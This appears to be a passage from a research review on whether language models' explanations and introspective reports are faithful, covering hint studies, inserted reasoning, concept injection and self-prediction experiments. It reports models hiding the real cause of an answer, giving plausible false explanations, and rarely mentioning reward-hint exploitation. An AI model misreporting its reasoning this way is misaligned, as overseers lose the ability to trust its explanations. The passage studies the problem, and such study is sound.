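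The conclusion about audience is also too strong. The largest model clearly used the information in the prompt, since in one example it produced 5,927 tokens for the researcher and 784 for the child. The failure of steering shows that the model did not adapt its answer through the direction the probe found. When Li and colleagues steered along all six directions together, the same model's score for audience expertise rose by 0.85, the largest change in that experiment.

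It is also doubtful that the probes detect metacognitive states at all. The prompts describe the supposed state in words, so a probe might only detect which instruction the model received. Consistent with this explanation, the probe for one state, effort, was already perfectly accurate at the first layer of a 30-billion-parameter model. Li and colleagues argue against the explanation because the probes still worked on a new set of questions, with an average accuracy of 81% for the Qwen models. However, they had put the same kinds of instruction before those questions. A model could report such a state correctly by rereading its prompt, which would not be evidence of privileged access.

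### Activity during the report

The evidence from Dadfar and from Martorell and Bianchi conflicts less than their conclusions do. Dadfar compared words with activations recorded while the model wrote them. The mood ratings in Martorell and Bianchi corresponded best to activations at the moment of answering. The studies suggest that some self-reports vary with what the model is computing as it produces them, but they provide little evidence that a report describes the model's state before the question.

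These studies also provide no evidence that self-descriptions are more trustworthy when internal measurements are steady. Dadfar did not test whether descriptions were more accurate in runs with a steadier norm, and his "shimmer" result concerns words that became more common as the norm became less steady. Martorell and Bianchi found that their rating question made the probe readings much more uniform. In the median combination of model and state, readings after the question varied a fifth as much as those at the start of an ordinary reply.

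The readings taken after the question were uniform but only weakly related to the model's undisturbed state, so most of the uniformity came from the question itself. Someone who looked only at those readings might conclude that the model had a stable mood and was reporting it.

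## Experiments where the real cause of an answer is known

A probe is an uncertain standard for judging a self-report, because it may measure something other than the state the model describes. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting the cause of an answer themselves, much as Johansson and colleagues did when they swapped photographs. The researchers then check whether the model's explanation mentions the planted cause.

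### Hints that change the answer

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 reasoning models with openly available weights on 498 multiple-choice questions. The procedure has four steps:

1. The model answers a question without a hint and chooses, say, C.
2. It gets the same question with a hint that favours a randomly chosen wrong option, say B. One hint states that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B.
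3. If the answer changes to B, Young counts the hint as the cause.
4. Another language model reads the reasoning trace and judges whether it acknowledges the hint.

The method goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), by Turpin and colleagues. By Young's account, they planted biases in prompts, such as an answer attributed to an authority, and found that models followed the biases without mentioning them in their reasoning. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) extended the test to six kinds of hint. Young reports that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

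The models in Young's study acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of such cases overall, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1, which was in both studies, scored 74.8% in Young's, almost twice its earlier rate, so these results don't show that newer models disclose their reasons more often. Young attributes DeepSeek-R1's increase to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model.

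The definition matters a great deal. Young scored every case in two ways. One method searched the trace for telltale words, such as "professor", and sent unclear cases to a panel of three language models. In the other, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint to reach its answer.

| Source of the hinted answer | Answers changed | Acknowledged, word search and panel | Acknowledged, Claude as judge |
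|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| An answer key in the question's data tags | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automatic grading system | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |

The traces nearly always mentioned the professor, but Claude judged only about half of them to rest on the professor's opinion. A model can mention a hint and still present its answer as the result of independent reasoning. The models' ranking also depends on the method. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first by word search and panel, at 98.9%, but seventh with Claude as judge, at 68.3%.

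Some of the answers may have changed for reasons other than the hint. Young also tried a version with no hint text that only moved the wrong option to the top of the list, and 186 of 5,976 answers changed to that option. If 186 of the 650 changes in the "earlier answer" condition also had nothing to do with the hint, and none of those traces acknowledged it, the acknowledgment rate for the remaining cases would be about 50% rather than 35.5%. This correction would matter much less for the other hints, which changed far more answers.

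Low rates of acknowledging hints are more informative than high ones. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) points out that a model could acknowledge every hint and still leave out other important causes, or include steps that had no effect on its answer. Planted hints are also artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found misleading reasoning on standard questions without them. For example, a model gave the same answer to logically contradictory questions and used different arguments to support it. Such a contradiction shows that the reasoning is flawed but, unlike a planted hint, does not identify the real cause of the answer.

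A hint's influence may be detectable before the model writes any reasoning. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) describes this test for what it calls motivated reasoning, in which the model would have answered differently without the hint. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) reports a finding by Mirtaheri and Belkin that probes on the model's activations before it began reasoning predicted whether it would use the hint as accurately as a language model that read the whole trace. This fits the idea that a model can choose the hinted answer first and justify it afterwards. But the probes may instead detect that the question is hard for the model, which would make the model easier to sway.

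### Causes that a model mentions only in its reasoning

Models may be more likely to mention a cause that looks suspicious. In Young's results, the hints about unauthorised access and the grading system had the highest acknowledgement rates with Claude as judge. Young also cites work by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

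Models often mention the hint in their reasoning but not in their final answer. A simple keyword count found references to it in about 87.5% of reasoning traces and only 28.6% of final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement. However, the prompt told them to select an answer and did not ask what had influenced it, so a brief answer could omit the hint without concealing anything. Asking the model for its reason would be a better test of concealment.

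### Asking for the reason directly

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, planted the cause in the reasoning trace. They asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and the models included Einstein more than 99% of the time. They then inserted a sentence at the start of the trace telling the model to leave Einstein out, so that the model continued as if it had written the sentence. One version gave hatred of humans as the reason. In a milder version, the reason was that pseudoscientific groups had co-opted Einstein's name. Afterwards, they asked the models why Einstein was missing.

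| Model | Item still listed, hateful reason | Item still listed, mild reason | Hateful reason disclosed | Mild reason disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The inserted text clearly changed the lists, but the models usually gave another explanation, such as wanting a range of scientific fields. The disclosure rates may be somewhat too low, because the number of follow-up questions equals the number of insertions, including those that failed to remove the item. If none of DeepSeek-R1's replies after failed insertions counted as disclosure, its rate for real omissions would be 63% with the mild reason, but still only 7% with the hateful one.

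The models probably had access to the cause even when they failed to report it. In one reply, the model said that its private reasoning had contained an emotionally charged instruction to avoid Einstein, so it could evidently still read the inserted text. Anyone else with the trace could have given the right explanation. The large difference between the two reasons suggests that the models avoided repeating an offensive motive, perhaps because of their safety training.

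Hao and colleagues also found strong activity along directions linked to sycophancy and deception while the models gave false explanations. This is consistent with concealment, but such directions may respond to the subject or tone of a conversation rather than to an intention to deceive.

The result seems to conflict with Young's finding that models readily acknowledged the hint about unauthorised access, but the two studies measured different things. Young checked whether the reasoning trace mentioned an outside influence, while Hao and colleagues checked whether the model admitted to the user that it had reasoned badly.

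### A schoolbook explanation for an unusual sum

Researchers can sometimes find the cause of an answer by tracing the calculation inside the model. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) starts from the fact that models learn their own strategies during training, which developers cannot easily see. For example, TechSpot reports that when Claude adds 36 and 59, one part of the model estimates a total of around 92 while another works on the final digits. Since 6 and 9 make 15, the total must end in 5, and the nearest such number to 92 is 95.

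When asked how it had found the answer, Claude described the schoolbook method of adding the ones and carrying the ten. That is how people do the sum, but not how Claude did it. The mismatch probably arose because the model learned to add and to explain addition from different kinds of examples, and nothing in its training required its explanation to match its method. Someone who knew nothing about Claude's activations would have given the same explanation, just as Nisbett and Wilson's observers could predict the reasons that participants gave.

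This is one type of problem in one family of models, so it cannot show how often such explanations are wrong.

### Guessing the sampling temperature

The sampling temperature is another cause that researchers can set exactly. A model could estimate the temperature better than other readers if it could detect that its own text contained words to which it had assigned a low probability.

Song and colleagues found no such advantage, and the models' guesses mostly followed the requested style. The subject of the sentence had a smaller effect. Three of the four models guessed a high temperature more often for sentences about unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a computer game) than for sentences about elephants.

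To look for an advantage, they took sentences written at low temperatures (0.5 or less) or high ones (1.5 or more) and compared three kinds of guess. A model guessed the temperature of a sentence it had just written, of one of its own sentences attributed to an unnamed model, or of another model's sentence. None beat chance. The models seem to have assumed that strange sentences come from high temperatures, and this failed because the request had determined how strange the sentences were.

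### Predicting one's own answers

Models do better at predicting their own answers, at least after training. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. For example, a model had to give the second letter of the word it would use to complete "Near the summits of Mount". If it would write "Fuji", the right answer is "u". The model had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

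Before training, the models did about as well as someone who always guessed the most common answer. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and fine-tuned other models on the same examples. If the examples supplied all the useful information, a second model should have predicted the first about as well as it predicted itself. These were the accuracies on new kinds of task:

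| Model making the prediction | Predicting Llama 3.1 70B | Predicting GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it, so the advantage can't come from one model being more capable in general. More training examples did not close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%.

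*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), by three of the researchers who ran the temperature study, raises another possibility. Differences in models' training data and in what they learn easily could give a model an advantage in predicting itself without introspection.

Another experiment by Binder and colleagues partly answers this objection. They fine-tuned the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, with no examples of predictions. Where this changed its behaviour, its predictions matched its new answers 35.4% of the time and its old ones 21.7%. Differences between two models cannot explain this gap, because both comparisons concern the same model.

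Binder and colleagues suggest that the model may work out internally what word it would write and then extract the letter, which they call self-simulation. This could produce a correct prediction without any information about why the model would choose that word. Self-simulation would also explain why the models could not predict features of longer outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write.

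The self-prediction advantage also disappeared when Binder and colleagues trained models to predict whether a hint or a question such as "Are you sure?" would change Llama's answer, the test most relevant to hint studies. Llama was right about itself 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time.

### Reporting preferences learned from examples

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested reports of the factors behind a choice. They made up 100 characters and gave each a type of decision, such as Macbeth choosing a flat. Each option had five attributes, and each character had a random weight between −100 and 100 for every attribute. The character chose the option with the higher score:

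$$U(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{5}w_i x_i$$

Here *x*<sub>i</sub> is the value of an attribute on a common scale and *w*<sub>i</sub> is its weight. Suppose Macbeth gives natural light a weight of 80 and ceiling height a weight of −40, and compares two flats that are equal on all other attributes. The first has values of 0.9 for light and 0.5 for height, so it gets 72 − 20 = 52 points from these two attributes. The second has values of 0.4 and 0.1 and gets 32 − 4 = 28, so he prefers the first.

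The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices per character, without stating the weights behind those choices. They then used each model's new choices to estimate the weights it had learned. In separate conversations, they asked the model how heavily it was weighting each attribute. The model could not look back at its decisions, and it could not use common sense to work out a preference such as whether Macbeth disliked high ceilings.

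They then fine-tuned the models on correct reports for half the characters and tested them on the other half. The table gives the correlations between the weights the models reported and the weights behind their choices.

| Stage | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, not trained on the choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Trained on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Also trained to report weights | 0.74 | 0.75 |

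The improvement carried over to 100 new characters for whom the models had learned no preferences. The models' choices for these characters depended on what they already assumed someone like Jean Valjean would want from a cereal. Training in self-report raised the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for the smaller model. This is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than the result for random weights, because another model might make many of the same assumptions and guess the weights. Comparing the models' reports with such guesses would show how much the models know about themselves.

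Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the models introspect, so the models may simply have stored a description of their preferences during training.

### Accurate reports that appear late in training

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for the internal difference between models that report their preferences accurately and models that do not. They repeated the training on Qwen3 models using adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a model while its original weights stay fixed. They never trained the models to report preferences.

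The 32-billion-parameter model learned to follow the intended preferences long before it could report them accurately. After 1,000 training steps, the preferences behind its choices correlated 0.82 with the intended ones, but only 0.25 with its own reports. After 3,000 steps, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83. Models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters also learned to choose well, but their reports ended up negatively correlated with their choices. A model can therefore follow a set of preferences consistently and still describe them wrongly.

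Where the preferences are stored in the network seems to matter. A 14-billion-parameter model's reports were much more accurate when Atkinson and colleagues trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers than when they trained all 40. Training only later layers did not help. They suggest that a preference must be stored early enough for the parts of the model that put information into words to use it.

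They also estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to choosing and to reporting, and compared the two patterns by cosine similarity. The similarity averaged 0.34 in 32 accurate models and 0.08 in 32 inaccurate ones. The accurate models therefore tended to use more of the same weights for both tasks, as one would expect if their reports were based on the information behind their choices.

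This is promising, but the researchers built all the accurate models on the 3,000-step version and all the inaccurate ones on the 1,000-step version, so the difference could reflect some other effect of longer training. Within the 1,000-step version alone, similarity was only weakly related to how accurately the model reported each character's preferences (r = 0.20). The two groups' scores also overlapped, so the method cannot yet show whether a particular model's report is grounded. Atkinson and colleagues note that an accurate model with a low score might be a "correct confabulator".

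### What favours a true reason

Training on true reports has the clearest benefit in these experiments, while training that rewards only good answers helps much less. According to Young, Anthropic's study found that rewarding good answers made models acknowledge hints modestly more often, but further training stopped helping. When training taught models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

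A model is more likely to give a plausible reason instead of the true one when a ready-made explanation exists. Claude could draw on many descriptions of schoolbook addition, but no text described Macbeth's random preferences. A model is also less likely to tell the user the true reason if that reason would look bad, as the hateful instructions did.

There is little evidence that asking for more explanation helps. When Hao and colleagues asked models directly for their reasons, the answers were still mostly false. Young found no consistent relationship between how long a model's reasoning was and how often it acknowledged hints. OLMo-3-7B-Think wrote the longest traces, with a median of 3,818 tokens, and acknowledged 56.9% of hints, while GPT-OSS-120B wrote a median of 951 tokens and acknowledged 84.9%. Young also reports that in Anthropic's study, traces that left out the hint were longer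 than those that mentioned it.

One result points the other way. When Atkinson and colleagues let the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reason before it answered, its reports stayed fairly accurate even at stages of training where they had been poor without reasoning. But the model also reasoned before making its choices in this test, so it may have stated some weights and then chosen accordingly. If so, the reasoning changed the behaviour as well as the report. The result also comes from a single training run.

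None of these studies gave models the same hints with and without a request to list everything that had influenced the answer. Such a test would also need to count false acknowledgements, because Young scored only the cases in which the hint had changed the answer. A model that always cited the professor would get a perfect score on those cases. If a metacognitive prompt raised acknowledgement from 60% to 90% when the hint mattered, and from 10% to 85% when it did not, the explanations would be less useful for telling when the hint mattered.

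## Experiments that plant an internal state and ask the model to notice it

A model can acknowledge a hint in its prompt by reading the text, without any access to its own activations. Concept injection rules this out because researchers change the model's activations and leave the text unchanged.

### How concept injection works

Lindsey works at Anthropic and could therefore alter the activations of its Claude models. His main experiment has five steps:

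1. He asks the model to "Tell me about bread" and records its activations just before it replies.
2. He subtracts the average of the activations for other words, which leaves a vector for bread.
3. In a new conversation, the prompt explains that a researcher can inject "thoughts" and will do so on half of the trials. It then asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.
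4. On injection trials, he multiplies the vector by a chosen strength and adds it at one layer, from just before the question to the end of the reply. On control trials, he adds nothing.
5. Another model judges the reply. To succeed, the reply must be coherent, claim a detection, name the concept, and claim the detection before it mentions the concept.

The order of events in the last step matters because a model can also notice an injection by reading its own output. In one reply, the model first denied any injected thought, then wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of an unrelated sentence, and then reported a thought about amphitheaters. Lindsey does not count such replies.

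Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which newer models have since replaced, did best, succeeding on about 20% of trials with the vector injected at a suitable strength about two-thirds of the way through the network. The standard Claude models made no false alarms in 100 control trials.

Most injections failed to produce a correct report. The model often missed weak ones, while very strong ones filled the reply with the injected concept or made it incoherent. Sometimes the model denied the injection while showing its influence. In one case, with the vector for "ocean" injected, it denied noticing anything and continued, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

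An injection might make a model more likely to say yes to any question. Lindsey checked this by injecting the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers no, and found no increase in affirmative answers. He also tested whether a model might claim to notice a thought only as a way to bring up the concept, using a prompt that invited the model to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still detected the injection in 18% of 50 trials, so a tendency to bring up the concept probably doesn't explain the main result.

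Even the successful replies contain details that nobody has verified. When researchers injected "constellations", the model described Orion and the Big Dipper "appearing vividly in my processing". The experiment supports the model's report that it detected something and its description of the general subject, but the model may have invented the vividness.

The model did much worse without an explanation of the set-up. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", Opus 4.1 said yes 20% of the time with no injection and 42% of the time with one. Only 2 of the 50 replies with an injection suggested any awareness of the concept. This broad question, which is closer to a typical self-examination prompt, produced many more false alarms than the specific question did.

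### Accepting a word the model did not choose

In another experiment, Lindsey did not tell the model that he might inject anything. He asked it to read a sentence and say what word came to mind, but forced its reply to be an unrelated word, such as "bread". When he then asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually said the word was an accident.

In other runs, he injected the vector for bread while the model read the sentence, before the forced reply. The model then disowned the word less often and sometimes invented a reason for thinking of bread. In one example it gave its reason confidently, while in another it began a strange explanation and then backed away from it.

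This resembles the photograph swaps by Johansson and colleagues, in which participants explained choices they had not made. But most of those participants missed the swap without further interference, while Claude usually rejected the forced word unless Lindsey had also altered its activations.

Injecting an unrelated concept did not have the same effect, and neither did injecting the matching concept after the forced word. Lindsey concludes that the model consults its earlier activations to judge whether it intended the word. Another possibility is that the injection changed what the model associated with the sentence, so that "bread" looked like a natural answer when it reconsidered the exchange. The model could still copy the sentence correctly, which shows that it had not lost the text but does not rule out a change in those associations.

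On either account, the model's claim of intention depends on its internal activity and is nevertheless false, because Lindsey supplied the word.

### Detecting a change without knowing what it is

Lindsey's main measure requires the model both to notice the injection and to name the concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, measured the two separately. They tested 821 concepts on two of the largest open-weight models, varying the layer and strength of the injection. The table gives the lowest and highest rates across layers, excluding incoherent replies.

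| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Injection detected | 3.6% to 53.9% | 4.3% to 31.7% |
| Concept named correctly | 1.3% to 13.9% | 0.7% to 12.9% |
| False alarms on control trials | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| Wrong guesses that were "apple" | 74.8% | 21.3% |

There were few control trials. A model with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 10% would still have a 5% chance of making no false alarms in 30 trials. But the gap between detection and naming is large, and the wrong guesses suggest that many of the names are default answers. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 3,542 were "apple". The second most common was "dog". Even excluding "apple", the guesses were more concrete and more positive than the concepts that Lederman and Mahowald had injected.

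They conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is, and then fill in a likely word. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, who notice an effect on themselves and supply a plausible cause. In that case, a model that says "I detect an injected thought about an apple" would be reporting something it detected but confabulating the apple.

The wrong guesses alone cannot establish this. If a model could read the concept on some trials and had no access to it on others, it would also fall back on a default word whenever access failed. Three further experiments make the conclusion more convincing:

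- The researchers replaced the model's "Ok" at the start of the conversation with the name of the concept, such as "Bread". Qwen's rate of correct naming rose by up to 17.7 percentage points and its detection rate by up to 11.4. Neither model made false alarms on control trials, even with the odd word in view.
- They stopped the injection before the reply began. Correct naming dropped sharply, which suggests that it depends on the vector pushing the model towards the word as it writes.
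- They recorded when in the reply each guess appeared. Wrong guesses came earlier than correct ones, as one would expect if the push takes time to overcome the default.

Some of Qwen's "yes" answers were not real detections. At many layers, Qwen was just as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say so about itself. Lederman and Mahowald therefore concentrated on settings where this happened less. Even in one of these settings, Qwen claimed in 29% of trials to feel as though it had hands, and agreed in 16.3% of coherent replies that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said yes more often when asked about its own injected thoughts, so it probably detected some of them, but the raw rate of 53.9% overstates how often.

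A model's activations can also carry a signal of an injection that the model denies. The researchers translated the activations at each layer into scores for "yes" and "no". On trials where the models denied an injection, the ratio of "yes" to "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than on control trials, but it fell again before the output. For unrelated questions whose answer was no, injection lowered the ratio. Some information about the injection therefore seems to be lost between the middle layers and the answer.

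### How the wording of the question matters

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide the best direct evidence on prompt wording in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*. They gave Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-235B seven versions of the prompt while keeping the injection the same. Lindsey is one of the researchers, so the study is not a fully independent check of his work.

| Version | What the prompt does | Result |
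|---|---|---|
| Original | Explains injection and gives a 50% chance of it | Moderate detection, no false alarms |
| Alternative | Invites the model to discuss any concept if it detects nothing | Moderate detection, no false alarms |
| Skeptical | Gives a 20% chance and asks for caution | Moderate detection, no false alarms |
| Anti-reward | Rewards detection but penalises naming any concept | Moderate detection, no false alarms |
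| Structured | Demands a fixed answer format | Detection suppressed in Gemma but not in Qwen |
| Hints | Describes injections as strong associations, or as something on the tip of the tongue | Less detection, more false alarms |
| Unprompted | Does not mention injection and asks whether the model notices anything unusual | Less detection, more false alarms |

The result with hints is the most informative about metacognitive prompting. The hints gave the model more guidance on what an injected thought might be like, but made its reports worse on both counts. They may supply language for a convincing answer without improving the model's access to the injection. The skeptical version, by contrast, misstated the chance of an injection but caused no false alarms.

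The role the model plays also matters. Gemma detected planted states less often when the researchers removed or reversed the usual user and assistant labels, but it still made no false alarms. It began to confabulate when they presented the exchange as a story or as a dialogue between characters called Alice and Bob. Asking a model to imagine an AI examining its own internal state is therefore a poor test of what the model itself can detect.

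Accurate background information may help models detect planted states. Macar and colleagues cite work by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues in which an explanation of how introspection could work in such models raised a smaller Qwen model's detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%. Such a rise is useful only if false alarms stay much rarer than detections.

### Where the ability comes from

Before its training as an assistant, Gemma claimed to detect an injection on 42.3% of trials without one and about 40% of trials with one, so its claims didn't indicate whether an injection had taken place. A clear difference between the two rates appeared only after further training.

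Macar and colleagues looked for the responsible stage in OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers have published versions from several points in its training. After an early stage that trains the model to imitate good replies, its detection rate was 11.5 points lower than its false-alarm rate. The next stage, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the model to favour the better of two replies. After the researchers ran their own small version of DPO, the detection rate was 14.4 points higher than the false-alarm rate. When they trained the model on only the better replies, the detection rate was 13.5 points lower than the false-alarm rate, so the contrast between good and bad replies seems to be essential. The subject of the replies hardly matters, and the researchers do not know why the contrast has this effect.

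Other parts of this training seem to hold detection back. Chat models learn to refuse some requests, and many learn to deny having thoughts. Macar and colleagues removed a direction linked to refusal from Gemma's activations and found these changes at a fairly low injection strength:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Injection detected | 10.8% | 63.8% |
| Injection detected and concept named | 4.6% | 24.1% |
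| False alarms | 0% | 7.3% |

Gemma's ordinary denials were therefore often wrong on injection trials, and the model had the information needed for a better answer. But the modified model also reported some injections that had not happened, and it still failed to name the concept for most of the injections it detected.

The researchers also trained a single vector that they added to Gemma's activations on every trial, whether or not they injected a concept. On 100 concepts not used in the training, the vector raised detection by 74.7 points and correct detection with naming by 54.7 points, without false alarms. They interpret this as bringing out an existing ability, since the vector left the pattern of important layers largely unchanged. Gemma can therefore report injections well after suitable training, but an unmodified model's reports are much less reliable.

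### Inside the detector

To trace the process in Gemma, Macar and colleagues used transcoders, separately trained approximations of parts of the network that break its activity into features. They describe a mechanism with two stages:

1. The injected vector activates "evidence carriers", a very large number of features in the layers just after the injection. Each responds to changes in certain directions.
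2. The evidence carriers suppress "gate" features in later layers. The gates are most active when there is no injection, and they push the model towards answering no. When they are suppressed enough, the model can answer yes.

When the researchers reset the gates to their values from a run without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied gate values from injection trials into runs without an injection, the false-positive rate was as high as 25.1%.

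Resetting the gates affected naming much less than detection. When the researchers started the model's reply with a claim of detection and let it complete the name of the concept, resetting the gates lowered accuracy only from 57.7% to 46.2%. The best layers for injection were also later for naming than for detection. These results agree well with Lederman and Mahowald's evidence that the two abilities are largely separate.

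Macar and colleagues took pairs of concepts that Gemma detected easily and injected the difference between their vectors in both directions. In 23.3% of the pairs, Gemma detected the injection in both directions. If detection came from one direction in the activations that produced a "yes", the opposite direction should have produced a "no", so the mechanism is more complicated than a push towards "yes".

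The gates also make the absence of false alarms less informative. Gemma answers "no" by default, so it can be correct on an undisturbed trial without checking anything.

### Text that imitates an injection

Singh and colleagues accept that concept injection gives a model information that an outsider cannot get from the prompt, but they question what the model does with it. In Lindsey's experiment, the trials with altered activations are also those where the model's state is unusual, so a general anomaly detector would get the same score as a model that recognised interventions on its activations.

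The researchers separated the two possibilities with what they call a gaslight condition. The prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with a concept and that everything it wants to say relates to that concept. This may well put the model in an unusual state, but they do not directly alter its activations.

When the only choices were an injected thought or nothing, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B largely reproduced Lindsey's result, but they also often classified the gaslight trials as injections. When the researchers added a third choice, that the text had been manipulated, Llama performed near chance and tended to answer that its activations had been altered, while Qwen tended to answer that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also succeeded with two choices and failed with three.

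This is good evidence that these models' reports do not specifically track interventions on their activations. The two-choice test is weaker evidence than it looks, because neither answer accurately described the gaslight trials. The three-choice test is fairer, but the right answer on a gaslight trial was visible in the prompt, so a model that misses it may be bad at following the instructions or comparing the options, not only at examining its own state.

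A model also doesn't need to know where a thought came from to monitor it. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a system could represent its own state correctly without knowing what caused it. Their result shows that success in Lindsey's test doesn't prove awareness of steering in particular. It leaves open whether the models represent their states at all, and it may not apply to the Claude models, whose activations the researchers could not alter.

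### Labels that the text gives away

Two other kinds of experiment ask a model to predict a measurement of its own activations. Ji-An and colleagues based theirs on neurofeedback, in which people see a reading of their brain activity and learn to recognise or control it. For the model, the procedure has three steps:

1. The researchers record the model's activations for short statements about right or wrong behaviour, and measure where each falls along a chosen direction.
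2. They divide the measurements into two groups and give each statement the label of its group.
3. They show the model a series of statements with their labels, and ask it to predict the label of a new one.

The models often predicted correctly, and Ji-An and colleagues took this as a sign that the models were monitoring their activations. Singh and colleagues point out that a model could instead notice that one label goes with bad behaviour. To remove this clue, they shuffled the moral labels before using them to find the direction. Every statement could still be measured along the new direction, but the direction no longer matched an obvious difference in meaning. The models' accuracy fell almost to what they would get by always choosing the more common label.

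This shows that success in the original task did not require privileged access. It is weaker evidence that models lack such access, because an arbitrary direction may be very hard to learn from a few examples, even for a system that can read it. Ji-An and colleagues had also used directions that capture the largest differences between activations, without reference to moral labels. Simple classifiers given only the representations of the input words, before any processing in context, did at least as well as the models on these directions.

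The second task, by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, concerns conflicts between what a model has learned and the information in its prompt. For example, the prompt gives evidence that Rome, rather than Paris, is the capital of France. The researchers measure how strongly the model's activations favour each answer, which they call belief dominance. They sort the measurements into three groups and ask the model to predict the group from examples.

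Singh and colleagues trained classifiers that saw only the two names, such as "France" and "Rome", and not the misleading evidence. The table compares the classifiers' accuracy with that of the models' own predictions.

| What to predict | Llama 3 70B about itself | Classifier for Llama | Gemma 3 27B about itself | Classifier for Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the learned answer | 46% | 50% | 48% | 57% |
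| Strength of the answer in the prompt | 54% | 55% | 42% | 50% |

The comparison shows that the names contain enough information for this level of accuracy, perhaps because they indicate how often each place appears in the training data. It does not show that the classifiers used the names better than the models did, because the classifiers could learn from up to 450 examples while the models saw 30. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also injected a vector for the answer in the prompt and found that the model's predictions changed. But a model that guesses from the names would also guess differently if someone altered its representation of a name.

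Ji-An and colleagues reported that models could control the measurement as well as predict it. Lindsey found something similar when he told Claude models to copy a sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about a word such as "aquariums". Their activations resembled the vector for the word more closely when they were told to think about it, though in most models a trace of the word remained when they were told not to. An instruction about a model's own thinking can therefore change its internal activity. Lindsey allows that this may not require introspection, since a model could use much the same process it uses when told to write about aquariums.

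### Finding the altered position

Zou and colleagues designed a task with an exact answer, so they don't need a language model to judge free-form replies. The prompt lists ten words or parts of words, each with a label. On some trials the researchers inject a concept at one of the ten positions. The tested model must give that position's label, or answer "none" if there was no injection. They score only its first token, so the model cannot use anything it has already written.

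They tested three small models with six sets of labels: digits, letters and number words, each in normal or shuffled order.

| Model | Altered position found, average | Range over label sets | "None" on unaltered prompts, average | Range over label sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 44–65% | 89% | 73–97% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 27–72% | 63% | 13–97% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 39–84% | 88% | 50–100% |

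Random guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time. Asking the model for the position answers the objection that injection merely makes it say yes, because a general bias toward yes would not help it find the right position.

On unaltered prompts, Llama made one false alarm in 30 when the labels were letters in alphabetical order, and 26 in 30 when they were shuffled digits. The labels have nothing to do with introspection, but changing them took Llama from almost always answering "none" correctly to usually giving a false alarm.

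The accuracy figures also apply only to favourable cases. Zou and colleagues chose the best layer and strength for each model, then kept the 300 concepts that model located most easily. In Llama and Gemma, they injected the vector at the first layer, at five or six times the size of the original activation. Such an early, large change may affect the model much as a very strange input word would, which would make the task less like noticing a thought.

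The researchers used two controls to test simpler explanations. When given random vectors of the same size, every model identified the right position in fewer than 7% of trials, and these vectors did not increase reports of an injection. Zou and colleagues conclude that the models respond to what is injected, not just to any large disturbance. But they had selected the concepts for success but not the random vectors, so part of the difference may come from the selection. Selecting the random vectors in the same way would make the comparison fairer.

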